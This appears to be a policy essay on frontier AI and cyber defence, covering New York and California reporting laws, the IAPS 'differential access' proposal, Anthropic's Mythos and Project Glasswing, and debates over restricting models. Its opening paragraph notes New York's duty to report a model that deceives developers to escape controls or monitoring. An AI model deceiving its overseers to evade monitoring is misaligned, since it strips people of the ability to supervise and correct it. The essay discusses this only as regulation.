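There are two partial exceptions. New York's law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This applies even if nobody has been hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. In California, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their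 assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the text of SB 53 reproduced by Sidley Austin. This is closer to the 2024 proposal, but it covers the company's internal use of the model, not what customers or thieves could do with it.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law specifies when a developer must restrict or withdraw a model. The laws also do less to get information to defenders. California's officials may share reports with the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not set up working groups to act on them. Individual Californian reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and legislators may receive redacted copies. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect.

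## Giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers

Warning defenders about a dangerous capability does little if they lack the tools to respond. In May 2025, Ee, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and three colleagues proposed that AI developers give defenders those tools first. Their IAPS report, *Asymmetry by Design*, written with support from the UK AI Security Institute, calls this "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

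Developers already restricted some abilities, such as writing malware. But the authors complained that developers usually asked how a criminal might misuse an ability, and seldom whether a security company or a hospital could use it safely. If a model is withheld from everyone, a hostile state may still steal it or train its own, and defenders then face attacks they have had no chance to prepare for. The authors call this danger an "offensive overhang".

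### Three approaches and how to choose

The report describes three approaches, from most to least open. Promote Access suits lower-risk abilities. The developer releases them widely, perhaps as an open-weight model, and may offer defenders discounts, early access or technical help. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its users are and gives more access to those it trusts more. Deny by Default is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a poorly funded gang attack as capably as a state. Only a few closely vetted defenders can use them, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments. A developer can combine the three approaches and apply different ones to different users of the same model.

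To choose, it first rates the model's cyber skills on a scale from the UK institute:

| Level | Equivalent skill |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Technical person with little security knowledge |
| 2 | Apprentice, with one to three years in the field |
| 3 | Practitioner, with three to ten years |
| 4 | Expert |
| 5 | Moderately resourced state |
| 6 | Well-resourced state |

The developer rates each area of skill separately, and the highest score determines the overall rating. The developer also has to account for how outsiders may improve the model's performance. In one case, researchers raised a model's score on a set of hacking exercises to 95%, up from 72% or less in earlier results, mainly by using better prompts and standard tools.

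Next the developer sets a goal, as specific as possible, and ranks the defenders who could help reach it. The ranking is based on maturity, which is how secure an organisation is and how readily it can adopt new tools, and criticality, which is how much depends on it. An organisation that scores high on both is a "keystone defender". The authors put keystone defenders and critical organisations with low maturity first, followed by "force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, who are less critical but skilled.

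Suppose a model scores 2 at detecting intruders and 5 at finding and exploiting flaws, and both an operating system maker and a water utility ask to use it. The developer goes by the higher score and treats the model as a state-level tool. That suggests either strict Manage Access or Deny by Default, though the report doesn't give a cutoff score between them. If the goal is to remove flaws from widely used software, the operating system maker is an obvious choice for access. In the report's sample scheme, it would be in the top tier, with almost no safeguards on its requests. The utility is critical too, but it may have no security staff and may fail the minimum standards for access. It would get a version that refuses dangerous requests, while the developer would give stronger tools to the companies that protect utilities.

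The result makes sense for the software maker but less so for the utility, which loses access because the model has a skill the utility hardly needs. The utility mostly wants to detect intruders, and this model has only apprentice-level skill at that task. The paper suggests building narrower versions of a model for particular defensive jobs, though it acknowledges that the methods need more research.

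A utility may not need a frontier model. The report reviews five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure, and in every one the main weakness was a bad setting rather than a flaw in the software. The hackers who attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, for example, used a remote login that lacked a second identity check. A cheap tool that looked for such mistakes would probably help a utility more than one that could find software flaws as well as a state's hackers can.

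### The four schemes and Project Glasswing

The report ends with four sample schemes:

| Scheme | Approach | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote Access | Many start-ups and established vendors get early access and public support to build tools for sectors such as energy |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage Access | Many vetted researchers can make requests that the model refuses from others, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable |
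| Rapid response force of keystone defenders | Manage Access | A small group uses advanced models to find flaws and detect attacks |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | Very few people use the model directly, and they stage state-grade mock attacks to show defenders their weaknesses |

The rapid response force addresses how slowly software flaws are fixed. Software companies usually release a product, find its flaws later, write patches and rely on customers to install them. This takes weeks or months at best, and some flaws stay open for years, such as the one behind EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency used from at least 2012 until the flaw became public in 2017. If AI speeds up attackers, these delays will be too long for a product with a billion users.

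Ee and his co-authors therefore wanted frontier developers to bring together a small, trusted coalition of companies such as Apple and the security firm CrowdStrike, perhaps with governments and bodies such as the Linux Foundation. Members would look for flaws in their software before releasing it, patch faster and search their own systems for intruders. They would accept identity checks and monitoring, and would need ways to cooperate without revealing trade secrets. If the model also had dangerous abilities in other fields, such as biology, the developer might remove them. Governments could provide money and some protection from competition law.

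Eleven months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched something similar. It announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, and Project Glasswing, which gave about fifty organisations access to the model. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the eleven founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Anthropic offered 100 million dollars in usage credits and donated 4 million to open-source security. The company reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

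Glasswing resembles the rapid response force in its members and main task, but not in the government's role. The force described in the report would have had public funding and legal protection. When Glasswing began, Anthropic was in open conflict with the US government. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in March, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

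OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is closer to the scheme for security researchers. It gives verified defenders different levels of access to models such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, and is meant to reach many more defenders than Glasswing does.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out that they had described such a coalition in 2025 and that three of the organisations they named became Glasswing partners. This is accurate, but they do not claim that Anthropic used their report, and the overlap is not evidence that it did, since anyone listing the organisations whose software the world depends on would probably name Apple and the Linux Foundation. Ee and Kraprayoon also say that their report coined the term "differential access". The report defined the term, but they offer no evidence that nobody had used it before. IAPS's *After Mythos* applies the term to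 Glasswing, but it comes from the same institute, so it is weak evidence of wider adoption.

### What to do with the head start

Most of *Beyond Glasswing* is about what programmes like these leave undone. Restricting a model creates an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a dangerous ability is first demonstrated and when it spreads. Ee and Kraprayoon compare the restriction to a lockdown, which helps only if a country uses the time to vaccinate people. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them. As a result, many people died when China lifted its restrictions.

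The buffer is easy to waste because AI speeds up finding flaws much more than fixing them. A company must test each patch in case it breaks something else, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did at airports around the world in 2024. The two authors want a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. Its three parts would be triage, translation and distribution.

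Triage means choosing who gets help first. Governments could start with companies that protect many customers, such as cloud providers, or with organisations whose failure would do the most harm. Ee and Kraprayoon prioritise energy, water, transport and communications on the civilian side, and the command systems for nuclear weapons on the military side. They also include widely shared software and security products, since attackers often enter through these. The list is long for triage, and they say little about who should wait, apart from shopping malls and, to some extent, hardware.

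Translation means turning a model into a tool that a hospital or utility can use. National laboratories could test tools on digital copies of industrial control systems, where mistakes do no damage. ARPA-H, the US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching security flaws in hospitals' systems. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give vendors a reason to build them.

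A pilot that autumn showed how much work it takes to make a model's output useful. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Otherwise, a few maintainers, often volunteers, would have had to sift through the findings themselves.

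The last part, distribution, is mostly about people. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest placing engineers inside organisations that cannot hire their own, as the software company Palantir does with its military customers, or creating a national service programme for such engineers. This partly addresses the main weakness of their earlier plan for Southeast Asia, which offered little to a hospital with no security budget. The vaccine comparison is least convincing here, because engineers have to fit a security tool to each utility's old and peculiar equipment, whereas every patient can receive the same dose. Ee and Kraprayoon expect the programme to cost far less than the cybercrime it would prevent, but they give no estimate of its cost.

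Others made similar proposals. In April 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* called on the federal government to extend Glasswing's methods to energy, water, transport and health care. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* presents trusted access as valuable only when combined with quick prioritisation and repair.

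It is harder to say whether the US government would do this. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and wider access to defensive tools for state and local authorities, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). But in July the Washington think tank FDD (2026) warned that the government had too few people who could judge which flaws mattered most. On 3 November Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter (2026) reported that states were securing the midterm elections largely on their own, after nearly two years of federal cuts.

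The US government also interrupted access. On 12 June, four days after the Lawfare article, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. The company was offering newer versions by November, but the episode showed that a defender that builds its security around one restricted model can suddenly lose access to it, a risk the Lawfare plan does not discuss.

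Governments have offensive interests too. Kraprayoon and Ee note in *When AI runs the operations* that in the national cyber strategy of March 2026, the government promised to use AI agents for "disruption" as well as defence. The 2025 report had anticipated a related problem with its fourth scheme. Companies might fear that an intelligence agency testing their systems would keep the flaws it found for its own attacks.

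### Openness, fairness and competition

Security researchers have long argued that software becomes safer when more people can examine it, and some of the best researchers are independent. The 2025 report acknowledges this and recommends that developers explain how they choose users and give vetted independents special access. However, it predicts that independents will be among the first to lose that access if a model suddenly becomes more capable, because there are so many of them to supervise. Saxe worries in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that restrictions will stop start-ups and independent researchers from inventing new defences. The report's recommendations address this concern for researchers a developer already trusts, but not for unknown researchers who might also have good ideas.

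Small organisations would also clearly lose out. Ee and his co-authors propose reaching them through their suppliers, which is efficient but makes them more dependent on those suppliers. According to Just Security's article, many organisations will move to services run by the few large companies with early access to the best models. Price could exclude others. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, so even a utility with permission to use it might not be able to afford it for routine work.

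Access also differs between countries. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, and both companies made offers to the European Union, but Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described the rest of the world as excluded. The White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations to Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon want to include allied defenders and send them engineers as well as software. That is more generous than Glasswing was at first, but much of Southeast Asia is not allied with the United States, and they had argued for including the region a year earlier.

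The strongest opponents reject the policy itself. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting advanced models does more harm than good in the long run, because it concentrates power and may push other countries towards Chinese AI. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restrictions divide AI's "haves" from its "have-nots" and make developers' claims harder to check. They respond that restrictions should be brief and should benefit defenders. This argument is weaker if governments never build the rest of the programme.

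Selective access also raises a narrower problem under competition law, because a developer that gives one security company its best model and refuses another can decide which of them succeeds. By June 2026 the leading developers were converging on selective access, which Axios called a new centre of power in cybersecurity. The 2025 report suggests that an independent body could vet applicants when one of them competes with the developer. It also suggests legal protection for coalitions, narrow enough not to favour established companies, but leaves the details to people with more legal expertise. FDD wants Congress to protect companies that share information about flaws, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. This would make cooperation safer but wouldn't help a company that was refused access.

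### How real the threat is, and how soon it spreads

The report acknowledged that nobody knew which AI-enabled attacks would matter most, which made it hard to justify restricting anyone's access to AI. Some of that uncertainty remains. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI makes cyber operations more efficient but not more effective. CNAS observed in February 2026 that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI abilities, so it cannot easily resolve this uncertainty.

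Still, the case for taking the threat seriously was much stronger by the end of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute judged Mythos a "step up" from other frontier models. CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) suggested that the predicted wave of AI-powered attacks was arriving that year. In October, InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reported Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source projects often fix their code in public before every user has the new version, so those clues can appear while many are still exposed.

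That same month, many websites went down at once, and there was talk of a "Vulnerability Apocalypse" and of PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) responded by calling for funding for open-source software. Whatever AI's role, the outage illustrated Ee and Kraprayoon's point that a weakness in one shared software component can affect organisations that have never heard of it.

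Better programming would prevent many of these flaws. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Cable said that nearly all the vulnerabilities frontier models find belong to familiar types. A design that rules out a whole type also protects against flaws nobody has found yet, and it works regardless of who has the best model. The 2025 report makes the same point in discussing its limitations, and lists secure design and multi-factor login among the most valuable defences.

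Differential access works only while attackers lack comparable models. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, while IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* gives seven months for Chinese models. By these estimates, defenders' head start would end in November or December 2026, counting from the announcement of Mythos. Both estimates are rough, and the lag in hacking ability may differ from the lag in general ability.

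It may have been shorter for some tasks. The security company Aisle gave small open-weight models the code in which Mythos had found its best-known flaws. All eight detected the main one, in the operating system FreeBSD, according to R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New*. One of the models cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models process. But the models were given the relevant code, whereas an attacker must first work out where to look in a huge program. Recognising a flaw is also easier than building a working attack, which Just Security's article identifies as Mythos's real advance. Cheap models can therefore do part of the job, which helps defenders with little money as well as attackers.

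Attackers can also steal access to a restricted model instead of waiting for an open-weight equivalent. At least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors within weeks of its launch. The 2025 report had warned that defenders with special access would become targets themselves, and each organisation added to a programme gives attackers another possible way to reach the model.
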